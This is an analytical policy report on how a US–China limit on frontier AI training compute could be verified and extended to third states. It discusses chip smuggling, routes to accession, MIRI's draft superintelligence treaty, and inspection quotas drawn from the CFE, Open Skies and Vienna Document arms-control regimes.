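The chips already abroad are a more immediate problem. Third states' share of the world's AI compute is about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for 35 such clusters, and a state that wanted to break the limit would need only one. The chips will not soon be obsolete either. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers could use H100-generation chips to build training supercomputers as capable as American ones for 50 per cent more money. If the limit stays fixed, a chip that is good enough for a forbidden run today will remain so until it breaks down. Washington could threaten to withhold replacements and future sales, but that would worry a government that wanted a single powerful model much less than one that planned to keep expanding its data centres.

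Smugglers get new chips past even well-funded controls. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Smuggling into China would probably fall if Beijing helped to police it, but the same traders could supply other buyers.

The two governments would also need more outside help than the plan accounts for, because the chip supply chain depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. American export rules already constrain these companies, so the three countries' governments might not have to sign anything, but they would have to tolerate the arrangement.

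For the next few years, the United States and China could probably prevent most leakage, measured as a share of computing power, but they could not rule out a single forbidden training run by a state that already had enough chips.

China might not want to take part in such a scheme. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American chip controls have pushed China towards self-sufficiency and blocked progress on a wider safety agreement. Beijing would have to help enforce a similar system against others, and it would probably ask for more chips in return. Granting that request might help inspectors. Alibaba and ByteDance rented chips abroad because they couldn't buy the best ones for use in China. If they could, more of their training would take place in China, where an agreement would give Americans a right to inspect it. But the extra chips would also reduce the American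 lead in computing power, which the chip controls are meant to protect.

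## Terms on which a third state could join a US–China regime

A third state could join or support a US–China regime by at least four legal routes.

| Route | Who inspects the third state | Whom it may inspect | Who sees the results | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accession to the US–China treaty | Both powers, and any other member with the right | Both powers, if the terms are equal | All members, unless the treaty limits this | The state withdraws, or the other members expel it |
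| Host agreement | China at American-run sites, the United States at Chinese-run sites | Nobody | The inspecting power and the operator's government | The host withdraws its consent |
| Parallel agreements with each power | Each power, on its own terms | Either power, if it can negotiate the right | The power that inspected | Either side ends one agreement, and the other continues |
| Unilateral pledge opened to inspection | Whoever the state invites | Nobody | Whoever the state invites | The state drops the pledge or the invitation |

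Accession could give a third state more than any other arrangement, but the two powers can refuse it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can accede only if the treaty provides for it or the existing parties agree, so Washington and Beijing would have to write an accession clause or negotiate over each newcomer. Expelling a member could be harder than admitting one. Under the Convention, unless the treaty has its own rule, the other parties must agree unanimously to end the treaty for a state in material breach. In a treaty with ten members, a single ally of the violator could therefore block its expulsion.

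A host agreement requires much less of a state, which must admit inspectors to foreign-run sites, as five NATO members did for American missiles in 1987, but accepts no limit on its own developers. The host still has some power over the two parties. If the UAE withdrew its consent to inspections, the United States would have to shut the American-run sites there or break its promise to China.

Parallel agreements would create the two-hub arrangement described earlier. A state could offer different terms to each power, which is useful for a government that trusts one much more than the other. But one agreement can also fail while the other continues. If Chinese and Indian troops clashed on their border again, India might send the Chinese inspectors home and keep the American ones, and China would have to rely on what the United States told it.

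A unilateral pledge is the quickest route because no other state has to sign anything, and it can still be legally binding. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly declaring that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. A government could model its inspections on the "voluntary offers" that Britain and the other recognised nuclear powers made to the IAEA. Each of these states lists civilian nuclear sites that the agency may inspect, but can remove a site from the list. A similar pledge for AI would reassure other states about the listed data centres, but they would learn little about the rest.

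### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text that starts with the United States and China. The team has since revised it. MIRI aims to stop anyone from building an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and to keep the ban in place for decades if necessary.

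The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Further training of models that predate the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. These limits are very low. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and Grok 4's training run used about 500 times that amount. To train a model with 10²³ FLOP, a British laboratory would have to hand over its code, open its data to supervised review, and then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

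The low ceiling largely explains why MIRI wants every country to join. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290 H100s for 100 days. At MIRI's price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, those chips would cost about $9 million, which almost any government could afford. MIRI expects that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt globally, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years.

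Within 120 days, every member must move all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and register them, then update the register every 90 days. Owners may keep their chips and continue to run existing models on them. A cluster of 16 could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Members must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and monitors track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents and is unsure about 1,000. It expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find, so the registration rule is hardest to enforce for the smallest clusters it covers.

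An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, makes decisions by consensus. It appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which runs the monitoring, and either Council member can veto that body's decisions. Other members may recommend amendments, but the Council can adopt amendments without their agreement. Only the United States and China have a right to everything the technical body learns, although the Council may invite some other members to its discussions and share sensitive information with them there. Other members don't pay for the monitoring, because Council members fund the regular budget.

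None of the draft's fifteen articles sets out how a state joins. MIRI expects most countries to join once they understand the danger, and the two powers can offer security and access to AI infrastructure or threaten sanctions. The Council "can be expanded", but the draft has no criteria for adding members, so a new member would need the consent of both powers. In practice, each important state would negotiate its own terms, as Thompson and Verdier's theory predicts for reluctant hosts. Taiwan, the main maker of AI chips, is a special case because China does not recognise it as a state. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

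By default, members do not sell AI chips or the machines to make them to states that stay out, though those states may still rent monitored chips in member states. If a non-member appeared to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, destroy a data centre by force. Other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

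Leaving is almost as burdensome. A state must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The draft has no procedure for expelling a violator, but the Council can order it to accept more monitoring or give up hardware. This makes sense because expulsion would end inspections when other states most wanted them.

MIRI also outlines a hypothetical, gradual path to such a regime, without recommending it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and secure communication channels, then notify each other of large training runs. Other countries would join by filling in the same standard reports. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

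### Objections to the draft

MIRI concedes that no government is now willing to sign such an agreement. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He points out that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

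The draft also restricts research, which MIRI calls "normally a bad idea", because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. So the draft bans work on more efficient training and lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A third state could find this harder to accept than a limit on its chips, because foreign officials would question its scientists about their ideas.

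Another objection is that a government could misuse chip registers and lists of researchers to control its own people. MIRI answers that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. This persuades people who expect superintelligence soon, but a government that doubts it is coming soon would see new surveillance and no matching benefit.

The draft's greatest weakness for third states seems to be its unequal distribution of rights. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, and each member must accept up to 20 a year. But the Council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. India, as an ordinary member, could not block an inspection of its own data centres, or obtain one of a Chinese data centre if Beijing objected. The Council could also lower the limits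 without India's vote, and India could leave only by giving up its clusters. MIRI argues that a small Council can act quickly as AI changes. That is a good reason to let a few states adjust a threshold, but it doesn't explain why they should be able to veto inspections of themselves.

The threat of force is also legally doubtful. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it. Members could promise not to punish one another for attacking a non-member, but they couldn't remove that country's protection under the UN Charter. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence, which lawyers usually tie to an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. Training a model in a data centre would be a difficult case under that standard.

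### Chinese and American positions on membership

Besides calling for a central UN role, China has founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China had proposed the organization a year earlier (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai.

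WAICO is independent of the UN, although its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Its stated aims are international cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI, and don't include inspections or limits on training. So far, China has mostly offered help. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that President Xi announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries the day after the signing and said China wanted to work with the Arab League, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, and many states under American chip controls would share that complaint.

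Chinese scholars disagree about which states should take part in AI governance. In May 2026, aisafetychina collected several of their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* and noted that they are not official policy. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that AI governance must include the Global South and cannot become a closed club of technological powers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted to extend the US–China understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then take it to the UN. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective framework. Beijing could reconcile these positions by settling the limits with Washington and asking the UN to endorse them.

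When the United States and China agreed in May to talk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called them the "two AI superpowers", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November he described the dialogue as a way to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. In keeping with President Trump's opposition to global regulation, his administration has dealt with other countries through supply-chain declarations and individual chip deals.

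Of the four routes, Washington would therefore probably prefer host agreements and parallel agreements, which let it bargain with one partner at a time. Beijing would have more reason to support accession open to all, partly because many third states with large data centres are American partners, and separate deals with them would leave Beijing dependent on Washington's cooperation. Neither government has published terms for admitting anyone.

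### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states could agree to inspections of some of the largest sites planned outside the United States and China. In return, they would mainly want chips, along with access to the best models and American protection. They would care less about a vote than about a promise that supplies will continue.

The UAE has made a similar bargain before. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing, which can both produce material for a bomb, in return for access to American nuclear technology. It also secured the right to ask for new terms if the United States gave a neighbour a better deal. Saudi Arabia resisted the same restriction for years, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that it would develop a nuclear weapon as soon as possible if Iran did. This history suggests that the UAE would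 accept strict limits in return for good technology if Saudi Arabia got nothing better, and that Saudi Arabia would want to know what its rivals had agreed to before it signed.

A host agreement would suit the UAE because Chinese inspectors could check the American companies' chips there without seeing any Emirati secrets. But it would not cover the roughly 100,000 chips a year that might go to G42. If those chips were equivalent to Nvidia's GB300, one year's supply would exceed the 64,000 needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days. The United States and China would therefore also need a promise about G42, probably through parallel agreements.

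Chinese access would also be a delicate subject. Under American pressure, the Emirati AI company G42 sold its investments in Chinese companies and began to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. After pushing China out of Emirati data centres, the United States would have to ask the UAE to admit Chinese inspectors. The Emirati government would reasonably want that request in writing, with an assurance that it would not lose its chips for agreeing.

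### The United Kingdom

Britain has less computing power to inspect. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. If each performs like an H100, the machine could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in five or six days, but it would need about seven years to match Grok 4's run. Britain's importance to an agreement therefore depends almost entirely on where the negotiators set the limit.

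Britain's experts may be more useful than its chips. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, so it employs people who could serve as inspectors. Because Google DeepMind is based in London, British cooperation would help with interviews and whistleblowers, although a nationality rule would probably count the company as American. British officials have also practised protecting secrets during inspections, in joint exercises with Norway that began in 2007. Officials used the exercises to study how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead without learning its design.

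In return, Britain would probably want a seat on whatever body makes the rules. It invited both the United States and China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Prime Minister Burnham now hopes to bring wealthy countries into an AI pact. As a recognised nuclear power and a permanent member of the UN Security Council, Britain is used to helping write such rules. MIRI accepts in its commentary that the Council's permanent members would join only if an agreement served their own interests.

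Chinese inspectors would be a problem for Britain too. In 2020 it ordered its telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, citing security. China, in turn, might see a British inspector as a second American one, because Britain and the United States share so much intelligence. Britain could start with a unilateral pledge and open selected sites to a mixed team, much as it opened civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA. It could do that within months, whereas a seat on the Council would need China's agreement.

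### India

India objects to treaties that put it in a lower class. The NPT recognises a state as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China tested in 1964 and joined as a nuclear power in 1992, after years of calling the treaty discriminatory. India first tested in 1974 and has never signed. It still objects that the treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. A US–China Council that set limits for everyone would again put China in the privileged group and leave India out of it.

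India's conduct shows that inspection itself is not the obstacle. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member, declared a previously secret stockpile in 1997 and finished destroying it under international inspection in 2009. It has also accepted unequal terms when it got enough in return. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, exempted India from a rule that had cut it off from nuclear trade, which let it obtain fuel and technology without signing the NPT. In exchange, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to the IAEA, but kept its military programme closed.

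A similar bargain on AI might open India's civilian data centres to inspection in exchange for a steady supply of chips, while exempting military sites. That exemption would be a large one, because AI chips can be used for military work much more easily than a power reactor can be used to produce a warhead. India could offer engineers, a large market and the consent needed to inspect foreign-owned sites on its territory. Google announced one such site in 2025, a $15 billion AI campus in Visakhapatnam. The Indian navy's eastern command has its headquarters in the same city, which would make Chinese inspections there awkward.

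Parallel agreements would be hard for India to conclude. After soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in 2020, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps as security threats. Accession would also be difficult. The two-member Council decides by consensus, as does the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China has held up India's application since 2016. India could expect the same treatment if it sought a seat on the Council. It would most likely accept either a treaty with equal rules for all or a special arrangement with neutral inspectors. The AI supply-chain declaration that India signed with the United States in November 2026 does not show which terms it would accept, because the declaration puts no limit on India's own developers.

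### Inspection without a right to inspect in return

Most states already accept one-sided nuclear inspection. All but five of the NPT's 191 parties joined as states without nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards, which the other five need not. This is the best evidence that a US–China regime could attract members without offering them equal rights.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), not for Washington or Moscow. The treaty promised the states under inspection access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations by the nuclear powers towards disarmament. West Germany, Japan and others still complained during the treaty talks that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. In December 1967 the United States and Britain each offered to open their own civilian plants to the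 IAEA. Inspections there could reveal little about two countries that openly had nuclear weapons, but the two governments made the offer because other states disliked being the only ones inspected.

Under a host or parallel agreement, the inspectors would come from a rival government, so a third state would be harder to persuade than the nuclear example suggests. The NATO countries that hosted missiles in 1987 did not ask to inspect Soviet bases in return, but their missiles were being removed. Chinese experts also expect reciprocity. According to aisafetychina, Cai rejects any arrangement in which China is "folded passively" into reviews that the United States defines alone. A Chinese negotiator would therefore struggle to justify asking India to accept terms that China would refuse from the United States.

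The UAE would probably accept one-sided inspection if it kept receiving chips. Saudi Arabia might do the same on terms no worse than the UAE's, and so might smaller hosts with little use for inspectors of their own. Britain might accept it for a limited period in exchange for a say in the rules. India would almost certainly refuse Chinese inspectors while it had no means of checking China.

The two powers could meet part of this demand without opening their data centres to many more governments. They could share a summary of their findings about each other, or let a third state's expert join some of their inspection teams. An Indian engineer on an American team in Inner Mongolia would give India some direct evidence without an additional inspection of China. China might still refuse the engineer a visa, so the treaty would have to specify who may reject an inspector, and how often.

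## Inspection quotas in the CFE and Open Skies treaties

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs. Both treaties let more than twenty states inspect one another using their own inspectors, without an international inspectorate. Each state had a passive quota, the number of inspections it had to accept in a period, and an active quota, the number it could carry out.

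### How the CFE treaty set its quotas

The 22 original signatories of the CFE treaty formed two groups, the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The treaty limited the weapons each group could keep, including a limit of 20,000 tanks. Every state had to declare its "objects of verification". The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, typically counted as an object a brigade, regiment or air wing that held weapons limited by the treaty, or a storage site. A base with two regiments counted as two objects.

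A state's passive quota was a percentage of the objects it had declared, and the percentage changed as the treaty went on.

| Phase | Length | Passive quota | Inspections for a state with 200 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the first declarations | 120 days | 20% | 40 |
| Destroying surplus weapons | 3 years | 10% a year | 20 a year |
| Checking what remained | 120 days | 20% | 40 |
| Rest of the treaty | No fixed end | 15% a year | 30 a year |

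The quota was highest when inspectors had new declarations to check. Visits to watch a state destroy weapons did not count towards the quota, and this exemption probably made a quota of 10 per cent acceptable in the middle years.

Inspectors could use part of the quota for "challenge inspections" of places a state had not declared, each covering up to 65 square kilometres. In the final phase, these could make up 23 per cent of the inspections on a state's territory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification* explains that a state could refuse a challenge inspection, but then had to give all reasonable assurance that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty.

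The protocol also limited who could use a state's quota. No state had to accept more than half of its yearly quota from any one country, so the United States could not conduct every inspection of the Soviet Union. A state could inspect a fellow member of its own group at most five times a year, and those inspections also counted toward the host's quota. Apart from these limits, each group decided how to divide its active quotas. Even the smallest state had to accept at least one inspection of a declared object each year.

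Because the quota depended on declarations, a state that declared less received fewer inspections. During the negotiations Soviet officials estimated that they had 1,500 objects, but in November 1990 they declared only about 900. The quota was 20 per cent of declared objects, so the first round of inspections fell from 300 to 180, and the American inspection agency cut its planned teams from 16 to eight. An AI agreement that counted buildings would have the same weakness, since a company could join four halls and declare them as one site. A quota based on chips or electrical power would be harder to shrink.

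Inspections of foreign forces counted against the quota of the state that owned the forces. An inspection of an American brigade in Germany counted against the American quota, and both countries provided escorts. At a shared base, each state was responsible for its own equipment. These rules would suit a campus in the UAE where American companies and G42 both keep chips. Chinese inspectors could visit the American companies' hall under the American quota and G42's hall under the Emirati quota, provided that the UAE was a full party.

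### NATO's committee and its shared database

NATO set up a Verification Coordinating Committee in Brussels in May 1990, six months before the CFE treaty was signed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *NATO's VCC*, an official American history, each of the 16 allies sent two representatives, who usually met monthly and decided by consensus. The committee divided the active quotas among the allies. It had a small permanent staff but no inspectors of its own.

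Much of the committee's early work was scheduling. A country had to admit only a few teams at a time, and only one team could be at a site. The committee therefore drew up a grid with the Eastern countries and Soviet military districts on one side and three-day periods on the other. Each ally signed up for the slots it wanted, and the staff negotiated when two wanted the same one. Most allies wanted to inspect Russia, somewhat fewer wanted Ukraine, and interest in the rest was much lower.

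Inspectors carried out about 450 inspections across 30 countries in the first 120 days of the CFE treaty, according to NATO (1993). Some worked in national teams and others in multinational ones. The allies put their inspection reports and the states' yearly declarations into a database called VERITY, so a Dutch official could read a British team's findings without sending another team.

NATO then extended this sharing to the Eastern states. The Federation of American Scientists' *Changes in Europe Influence CFE Treaty Implementation* reports that in January 1993 NATO invited Eastern inspectors to join its teams as guests, and Germany opened more than half of its inspections to them. In November NATO offered the Eastern states access to its VERITY database. All of them accepted except Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war with each other, so 28 of the 30 parties were using it by 1994.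 The treaty did not require this sharing, which happened because most of the former Warsaw Pact countries no longer saw NATO as an enemy. A US–China agreement could not count on a similar change.

The quotas reduced the number of visits, but governments still needed their own inspection services. All the European signatories set up a separate agency or a military staff office for the work, according to the history from the Federation of American Scientists. For a country with one large data centre, sending guests on other countries' inspection teams would be much cheaper than running an office that made one foreign inspection a year.

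### Bargaining over flights under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty set passive quotas for named states instead of calculating them from declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* lists 42 flights a year for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, four for Bulgaria and two for Portugal. Graef (2020) notes that the quotas roughly follow the size of each country's territory.

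Open Skies members negotiated active quotas every year in a commission in Vienna. Under the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002), a state's active quota could not exceed its passive quota. A state could use no more than half of its active quota on any one other state, and no more than half of that other state's passive quota. If the commission could not agree on a state's distribution within three weeks, its distribution from the previous year stayed in place.

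The first distribution of flights shows which countries the members worried about. Other states were allotted 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, eight of them for the United States. The United States had the same passive quota as Russia and Belarus, but only four flights over it were allotted, all to those two countries, because its allies did not ask to fly over it. Bulgaria's three flights were over Greece, Italy and Turkey. Small AI hosts with a rival nearby might likewise give priority to inspecting that rival.

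States could also form groups. Russia and Belarus shared one set of quotas, as did Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In a looser kind of group, members kept their own passive quotas but could redistribute their active ones. In return, an outside state could move some of its flights over one member to another member, as long as its total number of flights over the group did not rise.

The Open Skies treaty's most useful feature for a large membership was shared access to the results. All parties received a report of each flight and could buy copies of the images, according to Richter's *A Framework for Arms Control*. Portugal could therefore study photographs of a Russian base without flying there. New START, by contrast, kept most inspection findings between its two parties. Officials from the observed country also travelled on Open Skies flights, so that country could not easily claim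 later that the images were false.

States accepted this openness partly because the Open Skies Treaty limited what the cameras could record. Optical cameras could have a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, enough to tell types of armoured vehicle apart but not to examine their electronics. Every member also had to be able to buy the same equipment. An AI agreement would need a comparable limit on what inspectors share. They might give every member a site's chip count, total chip-hours and network layout, but withhold model code.

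### Ten AI states and forty sites

Suppose ten states have 40 frontier-scale sites. The United States has 16, China has ten, and eight other states share the remaining 14. If every state inspects every foreign site once a year, each site receives nine visits, for a total of 360. Now suppose the states adopt the CFE's long-term quota of 15 per cent of each host's sites, rounded up.

| Host | Sites | Visits without quotas | Visits with a 15% quota |
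|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 144 | 3 |
| China | 10 | 90 | 2 |
| Two states with three sites | 3 each | 27 each | 1 each |
| Two states with two sites | 2 each | 18 each | 1 each |
| Four states with one site | 1 each | 9 each | 1 each |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 13 |

The quota removes more than 96 per cent of the visits. The minimum of one inspection per host also shifts the burden towards small hosts, and India would probably object to that. Third states have 35 per cent of the sites but receive eight of the 13 inspections. A state with one site has it inspected every year, while fewer than a fifth of American sites are inspected annually.

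If each state's active quota equalled its passive quota, as Open Skies permitted, the United States could make three inspections, China two and each third state one. A possible division would be:

| Inspecting state | In the United States | In China | In third states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| China | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Eight third states | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total received | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |

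The 50 per cent rule would stop the United States from making both inspections in China. The two powers would therefore inspect each other once a year, whereas New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

A CFE-style division between blocs could let China see far more than it would under the Open Skies rule. Suppose seven third states side with the United States and one, with a single site, sides with China. The eight states in the American bloc would share three inspections of the Chinese bloc, while China and its partner would share up to ten inspections of the American bloc. China would need enough inspectors for most of those visits.

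A 15 per cent sample made sense for armies because each state had many objects and a militarily important violation would probably involve several of them. If a state with 200 objects hid extra tanks at 20 of them, 30 random inspections would have a 97 per cent chance of reaching at least one. A forbidden AI training run, however, might use only one site. With three random visits among 16 American sites, inspectors would have a 19 per cent chance of visiting that site that year. If the run lasted 100 days and left no record that inspectors could trust, they would also have to arrive while it was under way, which would reduce the chance to about 5 per cent.

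AI states would therefore need a much larger quota, but they could still avoid most of the duplication. Visiting every site once a year would take 40 inspections instead of 360 and might be enough if tamper-resistant logs covered the time between visits. Four visits a year would take 160 inspections, still less than half the unrestricted total. Each site would then receive four foreign teams a year instead of nine, if the states accepted one another's results.

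### What happened when the groups dissolved

The Warsaw Pact ended in July 1991, a year before the CFE treaty took effect, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. The treaty still treated its 14 Eastern members as a group, although they no longer had an alliance. NATO had a committee to settle who would inspect whom, while the Eastern states quarrelled over their shares of the inspections. By 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO, but the treaty still placed them in the same group as Russia.

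The break-up also weakened the limit of five inspections a year by each partner within a group. In 1990 the Soviet Union's five partners could have used 25 inspections a year, a small part of its quota of about 135 (15 per cent of 900 objects). After the break-up, Russia's 13 partners could in theory have used 65, more than the total Russia received, which Richter puts at almost 50 a year until 2007. The weaker limit probably mattered little, because most of these countries had no wish to protect Russia, but it shows that a rule written for two blocs can stop working when the membership changes.

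In 1996, Russia pressed to drop the groups. The United States and others resisted, saying the review conference was too short and had more urgent problems. An adapted treaty signed in 1999 replaced the bloc ceilings with limits for individual states and territories. Richter estimates that it would have raised inspections in Russia to 60 to 70 a year. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew troops from Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force.

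### Quotas that friends could use up

The Vienna Document, which dates from 1990 and was last reissued in 2011, is a political agreement among 57 states to exchange military information and accept a few visits. Each state must accept three inspections a year of areas where military activity may be taking place. States also receive evaluation visits to check declared units, but by 2021 these amounted to only three in Russia, two in France and one in each other state.

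With quotas this small, friendly countries could use up a state's inspections early in the year and leave none for its rivals. In 2014, Russia's quota ran out early. On 19 March, the day after Russia annexed Crimea, a Russian defence official said that a coming Ukrainian inspection would be the last that year because other states had used up the quota (Interfax, *Defense Ministry*, 2014).

Ordinary demand during a crisis seems enough to explain this, and there is no good evidence that states friendly to Russia arranged it. Ukraine received the last inspection, and *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019) cites an official count that 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five verification activities in Russia by the end of October.

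However, friendly states do inspect one another. Pozirk's *Belarusian military officers inspecting a site in Serbia* reports that Serbian officers visited a Belarusian brigade in June 2024, the first verification event in Belarus in four years. If Belarus owed only one evaluation visit that year, as in 2021, Serbia's visit filled the quota, regardless of its purpose. In the AI example, one visit by a friendly state would fill the quota of any of the eight third states. An AI treaty could prevent this by reserving some inspections for rivals or by not counting visits between partners toward the quota.

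A host that wants more inspectors can invite them. Ukraine did so in 2014, and 27 states had taken part in 19 verification activities there by the end of October. Richter adds that invitations outside the quota let Ukraine exclude Russian inspectors.

### Disputes over territory

Inspectors need the consent of whoever controls a territory, and accepting that consent can look like recognising the controller's claim to the territory. In March 2014 Ukraine invited foreign officers to visit Crimea under the Vienna Document, but armed men stopped them from entering. Attempts to inspect Northern Cyprus, Abkhazia and South Ossetia failed because the recognised government, the local authorities or both refused.

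A territorial dispute stopped Open Skies flights over countries that had no part in it. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent and restricted flights within 10 kilometres of their borders, using a treaty rule about states that were not parties. Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing Russian flights. The members worked around the problem until late 2017, when Russia would no longer accept the refusal and Georgia would not support any quota distribution that included a Russian flight over its territory. No regular flights took place anywhere in 2018, despite the treaty's fallback rule. Flights resumed in 2019 after Russia submitted a list that did not include a flight over Georgia, according to Interfax (2018).

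Taiwan's status could cause a similar deadlock in an AI agreement. If Taiwan had a frontier-scale site, China would object to a quota table that listed it as a state, while Taiwan would object to being part of China's quota. If every member had to approve the quotas each year, this dispute could hold up inspections in all the other countries.

### Withdrawals from both treaties

| Treaty | Russia | United States |
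|---|---|---|
| CFE | Suspended participation in 2007, left on 7 November 2023 | Suspended participation in 2023 |
| Open Skies | Left on 18 December 2021 | Left on 22 November 2020 |

The Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992* records both Open Skies dates. By NATO's count, inspectors had carried out almost 6,000 visits and the parties had destroyed more than 100,000 weapons by the time Russia left the CFE treaty. The treaty therefore succeeded for a time, and its inspections ended for reasons other than technical inadequacy. Russia left during its war in Ukraine, and the United States and Britain suspended the treaty the same year.

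The end of Open Skies is more useful for judging quotas. In May 2020 the Trump administration gave notice that the United States would withdraw, complaining of Russian restrictions that included a 500-kilometre limit on flights over the Kaliningrad exclave. Russia had set that limit after a Polish aircraft spent several hours over this small area in 2014. The administration also said satellites took better pictures. Many European members had no such satellites and wanted the treaty to continue.

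Russia could have stayed in the Open Skies Treaty and kept most of its flights, since it had flown over Europe about six times as often as over the United States. But it feared that European governments would pass images of Russia to Washington while Russia could no longer fly over America. It asked them to promise not to share the images and to keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. It found their answers unsatisfactory and gave notice of withdrawal in June 2021, after the Biden administration had decided not to rejoin.

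The Vienna Document ran into the same problem. Russia stopped admitting inspectors in early 2022, citing COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). The next year it withheld its military data. The Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine had refused to join the 2023 exchange. A Russian diplomat argued that both would still receive anything Russia sent to the other participating states, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023).

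### Whether AI states would share results in blocs

The ten states that signed the AI supply-chain declaration of November 2026 are the beginnings of a bloc on the American side. But they did not promise to share inspection results, and their companies compete with one another. A British inspector's notes on an Emirati data centre could be commercially valuable to an American firm, unlike a British count of Russian tanks shared with the Dutch. Allies would probably share conclusions and chip counts but withhold anything that revealed how a company trained its models.

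China has fewer potential members for a bloc, because few states in WAICO, its new AI organization, are likely to host frontier-scale computing soon. A Chinese bloc might contain only one or two states able to send inspectors, so the two sides would be as uneven as NATO and the Eastern group were after 1991.

Several important hosts don't fit in either bloc. India signed the American declaration but would resist letting Washington allocate its inspections. The UAE depends on American chips but would not want to treat China as an adversary. The United States and China could both claim an interest in Malaysia's Chinese-rented data centres, and neither would be an obvious choice to inspect them for the other.

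Individual quotas with a common record, as in Open Skies, would suit these states better than the CFE's division into two groups. Each member could choose which sites to inspect, and all would receive the same limited evidence. This would also make China less dependent on American summaries of events in the Gulf.

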